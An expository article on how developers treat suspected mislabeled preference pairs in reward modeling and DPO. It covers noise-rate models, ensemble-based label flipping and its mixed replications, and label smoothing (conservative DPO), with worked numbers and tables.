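# Flipping and label smoothing for suspected mislabeled preference pairs

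## Preference pairs, wrong labels and the noise rate

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response somebody preferred. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these pairs and train models on them to answer the way people like. Some of the records are wrong, for example because an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Training on a mislabeled pair pushes the model toward the response people like less.

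A developer who suspects that a preference pair is mislabeled can discard it, or keep it and change how the model trains on it. Flipping swaps the winner and the loser. Label smoothing keeps the order but trains the model to be less than certain of it. Other losses include an assumed noise rate, which is a guess at the share of pairs whose labels are reversed. All of these methods require some idea of how the labels went wrong, which is harder to get than it sounds because much of what looks like error in preference data isn't error.

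### How pairs come about and what training does with them

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had crowd workers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers chose the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from there. In separate conversations meant to provoke bad behavior, workers chose the more harmful reply instead. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers left out every comparison marked with the weakest strength and treated the rest as equal binary choices, so the data contain no ties.

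In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine responses to a prompt, and it then split each ranking into pairs. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and one misplaced response can spoil up to eight of them. Wrong labels in such data therefore probably come in clusters, but the usual noise models assume that each label goes wrong independently. Having a second person label every pair would expose many mistakes, but it takes more labeling time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers usually took one label per comparison in order to get as many comparisons as possible.

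To turn these choices into a training signal, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each response has a score. The margin m is the score of the recorded winner minus the score of the recorded loser, and the probability that a person prefers the winner is

P(winner over loser) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

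A margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Anthropic's researchers checked this curve against held-out comparisons. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed it very closely, and those trained on the mixture of helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident.

A reward model learns to produce the scores. Its loss on a pair with margin m is −log σ(m), which is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of −3. Training pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(m), the size of the loss's slope. This force is close to 0 when the model already agrees with the label and close to 1 when it firmly contradicts it. A mislabeled pair that the model firmly ranks correctly therefore gets nearly the strongest possible push. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned that this weighting can amplify the damage from wrong labels in *ROPO*, which presents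 a method that filters out noisy pairs during training.

Once the reward model exists, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. They started from the goal of reinforcement learning: get a high reward r, minus a penalty of strength β for drifting away from a frozen reference model. The language model that does this best gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

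r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one subtracts their rewards. What remains is a margin that needs only the trained model π and the reference:

m = β · ( log [π(winner) / π_ref(winner)] − log [π(loser) / π_ref(loser)] ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reward modeling both apply the loss −log σ(m) to a margin m, so a treatment for mislabeled pairs in one usually carries over to the other.

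### Wrong labels, ambiguous pairs and ordinary randomness

The standard picture of a wrong label has two steps. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a true preference comes out of the Bradley-Terry model and that chance then swaps the order with probability ε, the noise rate, which they keep below 1/2. The probability of the order that ends up in the data is then

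(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m).

In a mislabeled pair, the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. The pair still contains the preference, but in reverse, so flipping the label can recover it.

An ambiguous pair has two responses that are about equally good. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) give an example from Anthropic's data in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Their reward models scored the two replies almost identically. Flipping the label would not repair anything, because either order is arbitrary. In the formula above, σ(m) is 1/2, so the whole expression is 1/2 for any ε.

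Labels can also disagree because of the randomness that Bradley-Terry already allows. If the true margin is 1, about 27 of every 100 careful annotators will pick the lower-scoring response. Their labels are not mistakes under the model, and training needs them to learn that the margin is 1 and not 5. Flipping all 27 would make every label agree, and −log σ(m) would then keep pushing the margin up without limit.

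Papers don't always define the "true" preference in the same way. For Chowdhury and colleagues, it is the annotator's honest draw, which may favor the lower-scoring response. Liang and colleagues define noise in the same way, but when they analyze how well a loss can separate clean pairs from noisy ones, they assume that a clean label always has a probability above 1/2. Under that stricter definition, a dataset of close calls contains many "wrong" labels even if nobody made a mistake. Anyone comparing noise rates across papers should check which definition each paper uses.

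A single label often isn't enough to tell whether a swap took place. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) showed in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* that even an observer who knows the true margin m exactly, and who considers a swap as likely as not before seeing the label, misjudges whether one took place with probability 1 / (1 + e^|m|). This is 27% at a margin of 1 and about 5% at a margin of 3. For close pairs, mislabeling is therefore nearly indistinguishable from ordinary randomness in the data.

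### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Papers on noisy preferences usually begin with agreement figures. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. At OpenAI, the labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a second group, who had produced none of the data, agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite the 63% and the 72.6% as signs of incorrect and ambiguous preferences, and Liang and colleagues cite noise levels between 20% and 40% across many studies. However, 63% agreement does not imply that 37% of the labels are wrong.

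If two annotators both follow the Bradley-Terry model and each prefers the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.84, which corresponds to a true margin of about 1.6, this is 73%. A dataset in which every pair had that margin would therefore match OpenAI's agreement figure even if no pair were mislabeled. Real datasets surely contain some mislabeled pairs, but we can't tell how many from the agreement figure alone. Estimating a noise rate from it also requires assumptions about how hard the pairs are.

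The 63% figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample because their reward model also did several points worse on them than on the full test set. The largest reward model, trained on the crowd workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did. This is consistent with much of the disagreement being random error that training averages out.

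Annotators sometimes disagree because the question mixes two criteria. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains on helpfulness and safety as separate goals. Its crowd workers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task alike and were trying to be consistent.

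*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides the best evidence that some disagreement is error. The researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the original disagreement must have been oversight, though people may also simply give way to each other in discussion. Leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help the reward model. Labels with low confidence were less useful than the others but still better to include than to omit, which is not what one would expect if low agreement simply meant wrong labels.

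Agreement between workers can also hide errors. Anthropic's crowd workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work, and two workers fooled by the same dead link would agree on the wrong label.

### One noise rate for all pairs, or one for each

Chowdhury and colleagues use a uniform noise rate, so every pair has the same chance ε of a swapped label, whatever it contains. The advantage is that there is only one number to choose, and in practice they choose it by cross-validation. Liang and colleagues add that preference pairs don't need a separate error rate for each class, as ordinary classification often does. A labeler of photographs may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. In a preference pair, listing the responses in the other order turns "first response better" into "second response better", so the two directions of error are the same.

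Even with this symmetry, some pairs can be more error-prone than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) object in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the chance of an annotation error surely depends on what the annotator is reading. They keep the two-step picture but replace ε with a separate value for each pair. A logistic regression predicts this value from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the scores the model gives. Longer responses, for instance, require more attention from the annotator.

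Agreement between annotators varies a lot with the material. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, annotators agreed on 70% of helpfulness comparisons and 86% of harmlessness comparisons. In *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of instruction following with four human annotations per pair, agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the task category. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest summary comparisons and 80% of the easiest.

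These agreement rates are weaker support for a varying noise rate than they appear. Hard comparisons have small true margins, which also lower agreement. Margins of about 1.2 and 2.1 would produce 65% and 80% agreement with no wrong labels. The case for a noise rate that varies by pair rests more on common sense about tired annotators than on these numbers.

### The treatments on one scale

Two numbers are enough to describe the basic treatments. Let t be the target probability for the recorded order and w the weight on the pair's loss:

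loss = w · [ −t · log σ(m) − (1 − t) · log σ(−m) ].

The derivative with respect to the margin is w · (σ(m) − t). Training therefore pushes the margin up with force w · (t − σ(m)), or down if that is negative, and the push stops when σ(m) = t, at m = log [t / (1 − t)]. Here is what this gives for a pair whose label the model contradicts (m = −2) and for one whose label it accepts (m = 2):

| Treatment | t | w | Push at m = −2 | Push at m = 2 | Where the margin settles |
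|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | 1 | 1 | +0.88 | +0.12 | keeps rising |
| Smoothing, assumed noise rate ε′ = 0.1 | 1 − ε′ = 0.9 | 1 | +0.78 | +0.02 | 2.2 |
| Target of one half | 0.5 | 1 | +0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Flipping | 0 | 1 | −0.12 | −0.88 | keeps falling |
| Down-weighting by half | 1 | 0.5 | +0.44 | +0.06 | keeps rising |
| Dropping | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | wherever other pairs take it |

Down-weighting a pair reduces its influence on training but doesn't change which response the model is trained to prefer. A weight of 0 is the same as dropping the pair. Liang and colleagues learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each pair during training, with the sum of the weights fixed in advance, and proved that the optimal weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest.

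A target of 1/2 and a weight of 0 both seem to treat the label as worthless, but they affect training differently. With t = 1/2, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0, so training pulls the margin toward 0 even if the rest of the data support a margin of 2. With w = 0, the pair contributes nothing to the loss, and the rest of the data determine the margin. A target of 1/2 is right for a truly ambiguous pair, because Bradley-Terry assigns it a probability of 1/2. For a mislabeled pair it is a limited mistake, because the margin should be negative and the loss pulls it toward 0. In DPO, a margin of 0 means that the ratio of the two responses' probabilities is the same as in the reference model, so the responses aren't necessarily equally likely.

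*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each pair as a blend of clean, flipped and tied. Its loss for ties, log(1 + e^|m|), is also lowest at a margin of zero, but it pulls toward zero harder than the target of one half does. At a margin of 2 the force is 0.88, the same as for a flipped pair. Mistaking a pair for a tie is therefore harmful, and the paper's definition of a tie also includes pairs on which the model's margin is merely uninformative. On a separate dataset with several human judgments per pair, the average weight on the tied state moved in the right direction, but only slightly, from 0.081 where people were unanimous to 0.100 where most of them called a tie.

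Setting a pair's reliability to 1/2 can also have the same effect as dropping the pair, depending on where the reliability enters the loss. Xu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both put it inside the logarithm, in the exact probability of the recorded label. That probability is then ½σ(m) + ½σ(−m), which equals 1/2 for every margin m, so the loss is constant and the gradient is zero, as with w = 0. Label smoothing instead averages log σ(m) and log σ(−m), and this average changes with the margin.

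## Flipping the pairs that an ensemble of reward models votes against

In January 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to find mislabeled preference pairs and flip them, and later papers on flipping credit them with it. They train ten reward models on the preference data, average the ten margins for each pair, and flip the pairs whose average is negative. The method did well in their own experiments, but other groups have since had mixed results, partly because a negative average can have several causes besides a wrong label.

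### How the vote works

Wang and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 pairs of replies compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They set aside 10% of the pairs for validation and trained all ten reward models on the rest, in a different random order for each model. Every model started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2.

If m₁ to m₁₀ are the ten margins for a pair, their mean and standard deviation are

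μ = (m₁ + … + m₁₀) / 10

s = √( [(m₁ − μ)² + … + (m₁₀ − μ)²] / 10 ).

Wang and colleagues call the mean μ the preference strength of the pair. They give three examples, to which the last column adds the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the recorded order at a margin of μ:

| Request | Recorded winner | Recorded loser | μ | s | σ(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 | 0.3% |
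| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 | 50% |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 | 99.99% |

The test-taking pair is almost certainly mislabeled, and flipping it would turn a bad training example into a good one. The running pair is the ambiguous one from the previous section. Its standard deviation is about 80 times its mean, so the ten models probably disagree about which reply is better.

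The method averages the models' margins, although Wang and colleagues describe it as voting, so a model with a large margin counts for more than one with a small margin. If nine models give a pair a margin of 0.2 and the tenth gives it −2, the mean is −0.02 and the pair counts as suspect, even though nine of the ten models agree with the label.

The standard deviation plays no part in choosing which pairs to flip. When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by preference strength into 20 groups, the standard deviation was lowest in the middle and rose toward both ends. They interpret this as greater disagreement among the models on strong preferences and serious errors. The pattern may instead reflect differences in the scale of the models' scores. In the first and last examples in the table, the standard deviation is 13% and 11% of the size of the mean. If some reward models score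 on a scale about a tenth wider than others, the standard deviation will be higher for large margins than for small ones, even when all ten models agree about the pair.

### What a negative average picks out

About 25% of the training pairs, or roughly 38,000, had a negative mean. To check whether these labels were wrong, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. They sorted these pairs by preference strength and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those near zero, and only 16.4% of those in the lowest group.

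GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the original labels in the most negative 3% of the validation set. A developer who flips every negative pair also flips many that lie just below zero, where GPT-4 agrees with the label about half the time. If agreement rises in a straight line from 16.4% to 54.4%, GPT-4 would agree with the original label on about 35% of all negative pairs, and flipping them all would correct about two labels for every one it spoiled. This is a rough guess, but it shows that the benefit of flipping depends heavily on the cutoff the developer chooses.

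Wang and colleagues next split the training set into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a separate reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest groups predicted the validation labels worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The other six models were useful. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest groups and trained again, the resulting models were useful too.

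The success of the flipped groups adds little further evidence, because it mostly follows from the below-chance accuracy of models trained on the original labels. Suppose training on a group produces a reward model with scores r. Replacing every score with −r reverses the sign of every margin, so −r has the same loss on the flipped labels as r had on the original ones. Training on the flipped group should therefore produce scores close to −r, and an accuracy of 40% would become about 60%. Any group that produces a worse-than-chance model will look repaired after flipping.

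Ordinary randomness in the labels can also produce a result below chance, so that result doesn't prove the labels were mistakes. In a dataset with no mislabeled pairs where every true margin is 1.1, 25% of the labels would favor the lower-scoring response. A good reward model would give all of those pairs a negative margin, reproducing the 25%, and a model trained only on them would learn the preferences backwards, reproducing the result below chance.

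However, ordinary randomness can't easily explain the extreme cases. At a true margin of 5.86, an annotator following the model would choose the worse response about 3 times in 1,000. A strongly negative mean is therefore good evidence of a mistake if the reward models are roughly right about the pair, but a slightly negative mean is weak evidence. Flipping only the lowest tenth of the pairs, as Wang and colleagues did in some runs, is easier to defend than flipping the whole quarter with negative means.

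Wang and colleagues also tried label smoothing on separate groups of pairs. On the lowest tenth, it reduced the damage from wrong labels, as flipping did. On the group between 30% and 40%, where the two responses are nearly equal, it had almost no effect. It also helped on the strongest tenth, where few labels should be wrong. A reward model trained on that group alone quickly reached near-zero training loss while its validation loss rose, and they think it was learning superficial patterns. Smoothing kept the training loss from collapsing and improved the model. Reducing the damage from wrong labels therefore doesn't explain all of smoothing's benefit in these experiments.

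### Results on the whole dataset

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on all the data in five ways. The baseline used the original labels. "Flip" reversed the suspected ones. "Margin" kept the original labels and added a term to the loss that depends on each pair's preference strength. "Flip + Margin" combined the two, and "Soft Label + Margin" smoothed the labels of pairs with negative preference strength instead of flipping them. No run dropped the suspected pairs while keeping the rest of the recipe the same, so this comparison doesn't show whether flipping is better than dropping.

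They evaluated each model on three versions of the validation set, which had the original labels, GPT-4's labels, and only the pairs on which the two agreed. They report the results as curves, without a table of accuracies. On the original labels, the baseline and Margin scored higher than the three treatments that corrected labels, but the accuracy of both peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then fell. On the other two versions, their accuracy fluctuated a great deal, while the models with corrected labels were stable and did better overall.

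Wang and colleagues explain the baseline's lead on the original labels as overfitting to noise. The timing fits, because one pass through the data takes about 4,800 steps, so accuracy began to fall at about the point where the model started seeing the same labels again. But memorizing random errors in the training set can't help a model predict random errors in a different set. If a model ranks a share a of the validation pairs correctly and a random share ε of their labels is wrong, its measured accuracy is

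(1 − ε) · a + ε · (1 − a).

For any ε below one half, this score rises with a. At ε = 0.2, a model that is right 75% of the time scores 65%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. Random errors bring the two scores closer together but don't change which is higher.

The baseline can lead on the original labels while being worse at the true preferences only if the supposed errors follow a pattern that appears in both the training and validation sets. The pattern could be a bad habit of the crowd workers, such as favoring responses with broken web links. It could also be a real preference that GPT-4 didn't share, in which case the baseline's lead is legitimate and flipping removed real information. Results on the three validation sets can't distinguish between these explanations. The most trustworthy set contains only pairs on which GPT-4 and the original annotators agree, so it leaves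 out the disputed ones.

Wang and colleagues also found that the methods differed mostly on validation pairs with negative or near-zero preference strength. On the remaining, normal pairs, flipping and smoothing did better than the baseline. This is encouraging, but they used the same ten reward models to choose which labels to flip and which validation pairs to count as normal. A model trained on labels moved toward the ensemble's predictions should do well on pairs whose labels already match those predictions.

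Flipping also made the reward model confident sooner. Its predicted probabilities gathered near 0 and 1 after about 5,000 steps in a run that flipped the lowest 10% of pairs, compared with about 10,000 in the baseline. Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that wrong labels no longer hold back learning. One would also expect this if some of the flipped labels were genuine minority preferences, because flipping them makes close calls look one-sided.

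Finally, they used the reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization). They removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model so that differences between the reward models would show. The drift grew steadily with the three corrected reward models, whereas with the baseline and Margin models it grew rapidly and unevenly late in training. The perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, also fluctuated less with the corrected models.

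GPT-4 then compared the resulting language models' answers to 100 ordinary prompts and 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. All four treatments clearly improved on the baseline for the harmful prompts and improved less on the ordinary ones. The Margin treatment changed no labels and also beat the baseline, so label correction can't explain all of the improvement. With 100 prompts, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between treatments could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues list incomplete evaluation as a limitation of their work.

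### Can reward models judge the labels they learned from?

A reward model can detect wrong labels even in its own training data. Suppose annotators prefer one kind of response 90% of the time and a random quarter of the labels are reversed. The preferred kind then wins in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the recorded pairs. A reward model that learns this gives the preferred kind a margin of about 0.85, instead of 2.2 without the reversals, but the sign is still correct. A mislabeled pair of this kind gets a negative margin because the many similar pairs outweigh its one wrong label.

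*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested this kind of robustness by deliberately reversing labels in the training data. Reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. This supports using them to find random errors, but it also makes flipping less valuable, because correcting random errors won't improve a reward model's accuracy much when they affect less than 30% of the labels. Flipping can help more when errors follow a pattern, but those errors are harder for the ensemble to find.

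If annotators get a certain kind of pair wrong more than half the time, the reward models learn the mistake. They then give negative margins to the few correctly labeled pairs, and flipping those makes the data worse. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *RLTHF* that a model can correct little on its own. They trained a reward model on labels from GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, used its margins to clean the data for the next reward model, and repeated this five times. Measured against human labels that they had first corrected by flipping, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.7% on HH-RLHF and from 74.7% to 75.2% on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. When people relabeled a well-chosen 4% of the working data in each round, accuracy reached 87.7% on HH-RLHF and 83.7% on TL;DR.

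Ten models don't solve this problem if they all make the same mistakes. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) explains that fine-tuning one pretrained language model several times with different random seeds produces very similar models, so combining them usually helps only a little. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found the same weakness in reward models. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, others fine-tuned from the same pretrained model also tended to overrate its choice. Reward models that started from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less.

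The ten reward models in Wang and colleagues' ensemble share a starting model and training data. If their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.9 (a figure chosen for illustration), averaging all ten reduces the error variance by only 9%, to 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91 times that of a single model. A low standard deviation among the ten is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they could all make the same mistakes.

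If reward models memorize a wrong label, they give the pair a positive margin and the error goes undetected. Wang and colleagues' training curves suggest that this isn't a serious problem early in training. Accuracy on the training and validation pairs rose nearly together during the first pass through the data. The two diverged only in later passes, when training accuracy kept climbing and validation accuracy stalled. Their settings specify a single pass for reward models, which seems wise for an ensemble that will be used to check its own training labels.

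The check against GPT-4 was slightly easier than the method's actual task because it used validation pairs, whose labels the ten models had never seen. The method flips training pairs, whose labels all ten models had learned from, so the 16.4% agreement may not hold exactly for those pairs.

GPT-4 isn't an ideal judge either. Wang and colleagues report that it agreed with human annotators 91% of the time, and that the annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time. But they measured this when evaluating trained models, and the disputed pairs in HH-RLHF may well be harder to judge. GPT-4 and the reward models could also both favor answers that the crowd workers didn't, such as long and detailed ones. Agreement between GPT-4 and the reward models would then be weak evidence that the workers made a mistake.

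### What happened when others tried it

The most favorable later result comes from Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, who needed cleaner labels for their own experiments. They trained one reward model, instead of ten, on all the original labels and flipped every pair with a negative margin. They flipped 25% of HH-RLHF, the same share that Wang and colleagues had found, and 20% of TL;DR. They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters by DPO on the original and on the flipped data, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each result with the model before DPO. The win rate rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with the flipped ones on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the choice of prompts could explain the improvement on TL;DR, but the one on HH-RLHF is too large for that.

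Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, got the opposite result on the same dataset. They compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets, including a close copy of Wang and colleagues' method. For that copy, they trained eight reward models on each dataset with different random seeds and averaged the models' margins on each pair. They then flipped or removed the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of pairs with the lowest averages, and reported whichever share worked best. They also tested a committee of six publicly available reward models trained by other developers, counting a pair as suspect if more than half of the six scored the recorded loser higher.

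After cleaning, they trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters by DPO and had a separate reward model score its answers. These are the average scores, where higher is better:

| Dataset | Original labels | Eight own models, flip | Eight own models, remove | Six outside models, flip | Six outside models, remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 5.25 | 6.33 | 7.01 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.03 | 4.25 |
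| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.13 | 6.48 | 3.18 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.21 | 6.53 | 5.46 | 6.83 |

Flipping with the dataset's own models lowered the score on three datasets and left it almost unchanged on the fourth, UltraFeedback, even though Yeh and Li had picked the most favorable share each time. Two other reward models they used as a check also scored the untreated model higher on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, but disagreed on PKU-SafeRLHF.

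With the outside committee, flipping helped on HH-RLHF and did harm elsewhere. The gain on HH-RLHF suggests that flipping can work on this dataset with different judges, though some of the six may have been trained on its labels. When GPT-4o compared 200 answers from each cleaned model with those of the untreated one, the cleaned model won or tied 69.5% of the time with flips from the outside committee and 52.0% with flips from the dataset's own models. Because these figures include ties, the second model could easily have been worse than the untreated one. Processing HH-RLHF with the outside committee took less than 6 hours on four H200 graphics processors, compared with up to 16 hours to train and run the dataset's own eight models.

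The overall pattern deserves more weight than any single score, because some of the scores are erratic. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that a majority of the outside committee rejected raised the score to 8.48, but removing only those that all six rejected lowered it to 3.27. The second set is a subset of the first, so it is hard to see why removing it should be so harmful. Yeh and Li give one score per setting, and a difference like this suggests that training runs can vary for reasons unrelated to the labels.

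Their explanation for the poor results is that many suspected pairs aren't mislabeled. They read 50 pairs from HelpSteer2 that the outside committee had rejected and 50 that it had accepted. Many of the rejected ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so swapping them doesn't help. Some of the other rejected pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

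Yeh and Li's training procedure may also have made wrong flips more harmful. Before DPO, they fine-tuned the language model to imitate the winning response in each pair of the cleaned dataset. A wrong flip therefore trained the model first to imitate the worse response and then, during DPO, to prefer it. In the comparison by Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, flipping seems to have affected only the DPO stage. This difference could partly explain why the two papers report conflicting results on HH-RLHF, though they also used different language models and judges.

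In another of the 13 methods in Yeh and Li's benchmark, GPT-4o scored both responses, and the label was flipped whenever the recorded loser scored higher. This lowered the average score on all four datasets, for instance from 6.00 to 5.77 on HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, a different model, but the result is a reason not to treat a GPT model's disagreement with a label as proof that the label is wrong.

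One obvious improvement is to score each pair only with models that weren't trained on it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They split the data in half at random, trained a model by DPO on each half, and computed its loss on the other half. Three such splits gave them six models and three held-out losses for every pair. In a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, they flipped the 40% with the highest average loss. Training on the highest-loss pairs had made the language model worse, and flipping them didn't prevent this.

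Gao and colleagues conclude that label errors weren't the main cause. They argue that these pairs are too difficult for the model to learn from, and in their experiments larger models could use more of them. But their trial is a harsh test of flipping. They flipped a fixed share of the pairs, regardless of how many had a negative margin (a loss above 0.69). The dataset has a reputation for high quality, and 40% is far more than its likely noise rate, so many of the flipped labels were probably right.

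In a second test, they used a single outside reward model, ArmoRM, to decide which UltraFeedback labels to flip. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, rose slightly, from 12.5% to 13.1% for one language model and from 15.5% to 15.9% for another. However, ArmoRM wasn't fully independent, because its training data included ratings from UltraFeedback, and it may have memorized some of the judgments it was supposed to check.

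None of these papers compares models trained on the labels they check with models trained on other labels, while keeping everything else the same. A fair trial on HH-RLHF would train one ensemble on all the pairs and another on separate halves, with each half scored by the models trained on the other. It would then flip the same number of strongly negative pairs for each ensemble and have people relabel a random sample of the flipped pairs without seeing the original labels.

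## Label smoothing

Flipping requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair, and a wrong decision turns a good label into a bad one. Label smoothing needs only a guess at how many labels are wrong. The developer chooses an assumed noise rate ε′ and trains with the loss

loss = −(1 − ε′) · log σ(m) − ε′ · log σ(−m).

The label-smoothed loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss on the recorded order and on the opposite order, with weight ε′ on the opposite order. With ε′ = 0.1, the model learns to give the recorded winner a 90% chance of being the better response, instead of a chance as close to 100% as possible.

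Researchers have used label smoothing in image classifiers since at least 2016. Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, applied it to DPO in a 2023 note, "A note on DPO with noisy preferences and relationship to IPO". Chowdhury and colleagues credit him with the name conservative DPO, or cDPO. They derive the same loss by starting from the exact log-probability of a recorded label at noise rate ε′ and replacing the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms. By Jensen's inequality, the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact one. The bound is loose at large margins, where the exact loss levels off at −log(1 − ε′) and the smoothed loss keeps rising.

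Libraries use the term differently, so developers should check which loss theirs applies. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo*, the label_smoothing parameter produces the loss above. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* describes a parameter with the same name, but only for two other losses. One is Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO, which changes the push on each pair in the opposite direction from the loss above. Both libraries set the parameter to 0 by default.

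### A constant pull against large margins

Since σ(m) / σ(−m) = e^m, the difference log σ(m) − log σ(−m) is simply m. Substituting this into the smoothed loss gives

loss = −log σ(m) + ε′ · m.

Smoothing is therefore the same as keeping the DPO loss and charging a fixed price ε′ for every unit of margin. The upward push on the margin becomes σ(−m) − ε′, which is DPO's push minus a constant:

| Margin | DPO | Smoothing at 0.1 | Smoothing at 0.2 |
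|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.75 |
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 4 | +0.02 | −0.08 | −0.18 |

Subtracting 0.1 makes little difference when the push is large. If the model confidently ranks a mislabeled pair correctly, at a margin of −3, smoothing at 0.1 removes only about a tenth of the push toward the wrong label. If the model already ranks a pair as labeled, at a margin of 2, smoothing removes about five sixths of the push. Smoothing therefore mainly restrains training on pairs the model has already learned, while mislabeled pairs that it ranks correctly still push it in the wrong direction at nearly full strength.

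*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) formalizes this criticism by measuring how far a small share of flipped pairs moves the trained model. Ideally, a flipped pair's influence would fall to zero as the model contradicts it more strongly, and the paper argues that cDPO lacks this property. The paper's formula for cDPO has a minus sign where the loss has a plus, but the conclusion also holds for the correct loss, because the push approaches 1 − ε′ as the margin becomes very negative.

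### Where the margin stops

For a single label, the push is zero when σ(−m) = ε′, which gives the best margin

m = log [(1 − ε′) / ε′].

The best margin is 4.60 at ε′ = 0.01, 2.20 at 0.1, 1.39 at 0.2 and 0.85 at 0.3. Above it, the gradient reverses, and training favors the recorded loser until the margin falls back to that value.

The limit allows a larger change in the model's probabilities than a margin of 2.20 suggests. In DPO, m is β times the change in the log-ratio of the two responses' probabilities, and both libraries use β = 0.1 by default. A margin of 2.20 therefore corresponds to a change of 22 in the log-ratio, so the winner can become 3.5 billion times more likely relative to the loser than it was in the reference model. The change per token is much smaller. If each response is 200 tokens long, the model can reach this margin by making each token of the winner about 5% more likely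 and each token of the loser about 5% less likely.

Ordinary DPO has no such limit for a label that the model can memorize. β changes how quickly the model drifts from the reference but never stops the drift. Identity preference optimization (IPO) avoids this by replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared one, (m − 1/2)², which stops the margin at 1/2. Smoothing with ε′ = 0.38 would stop the margin at the same value. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes both methods as classification with soft labels, and both keep the penalty for drifting effective.

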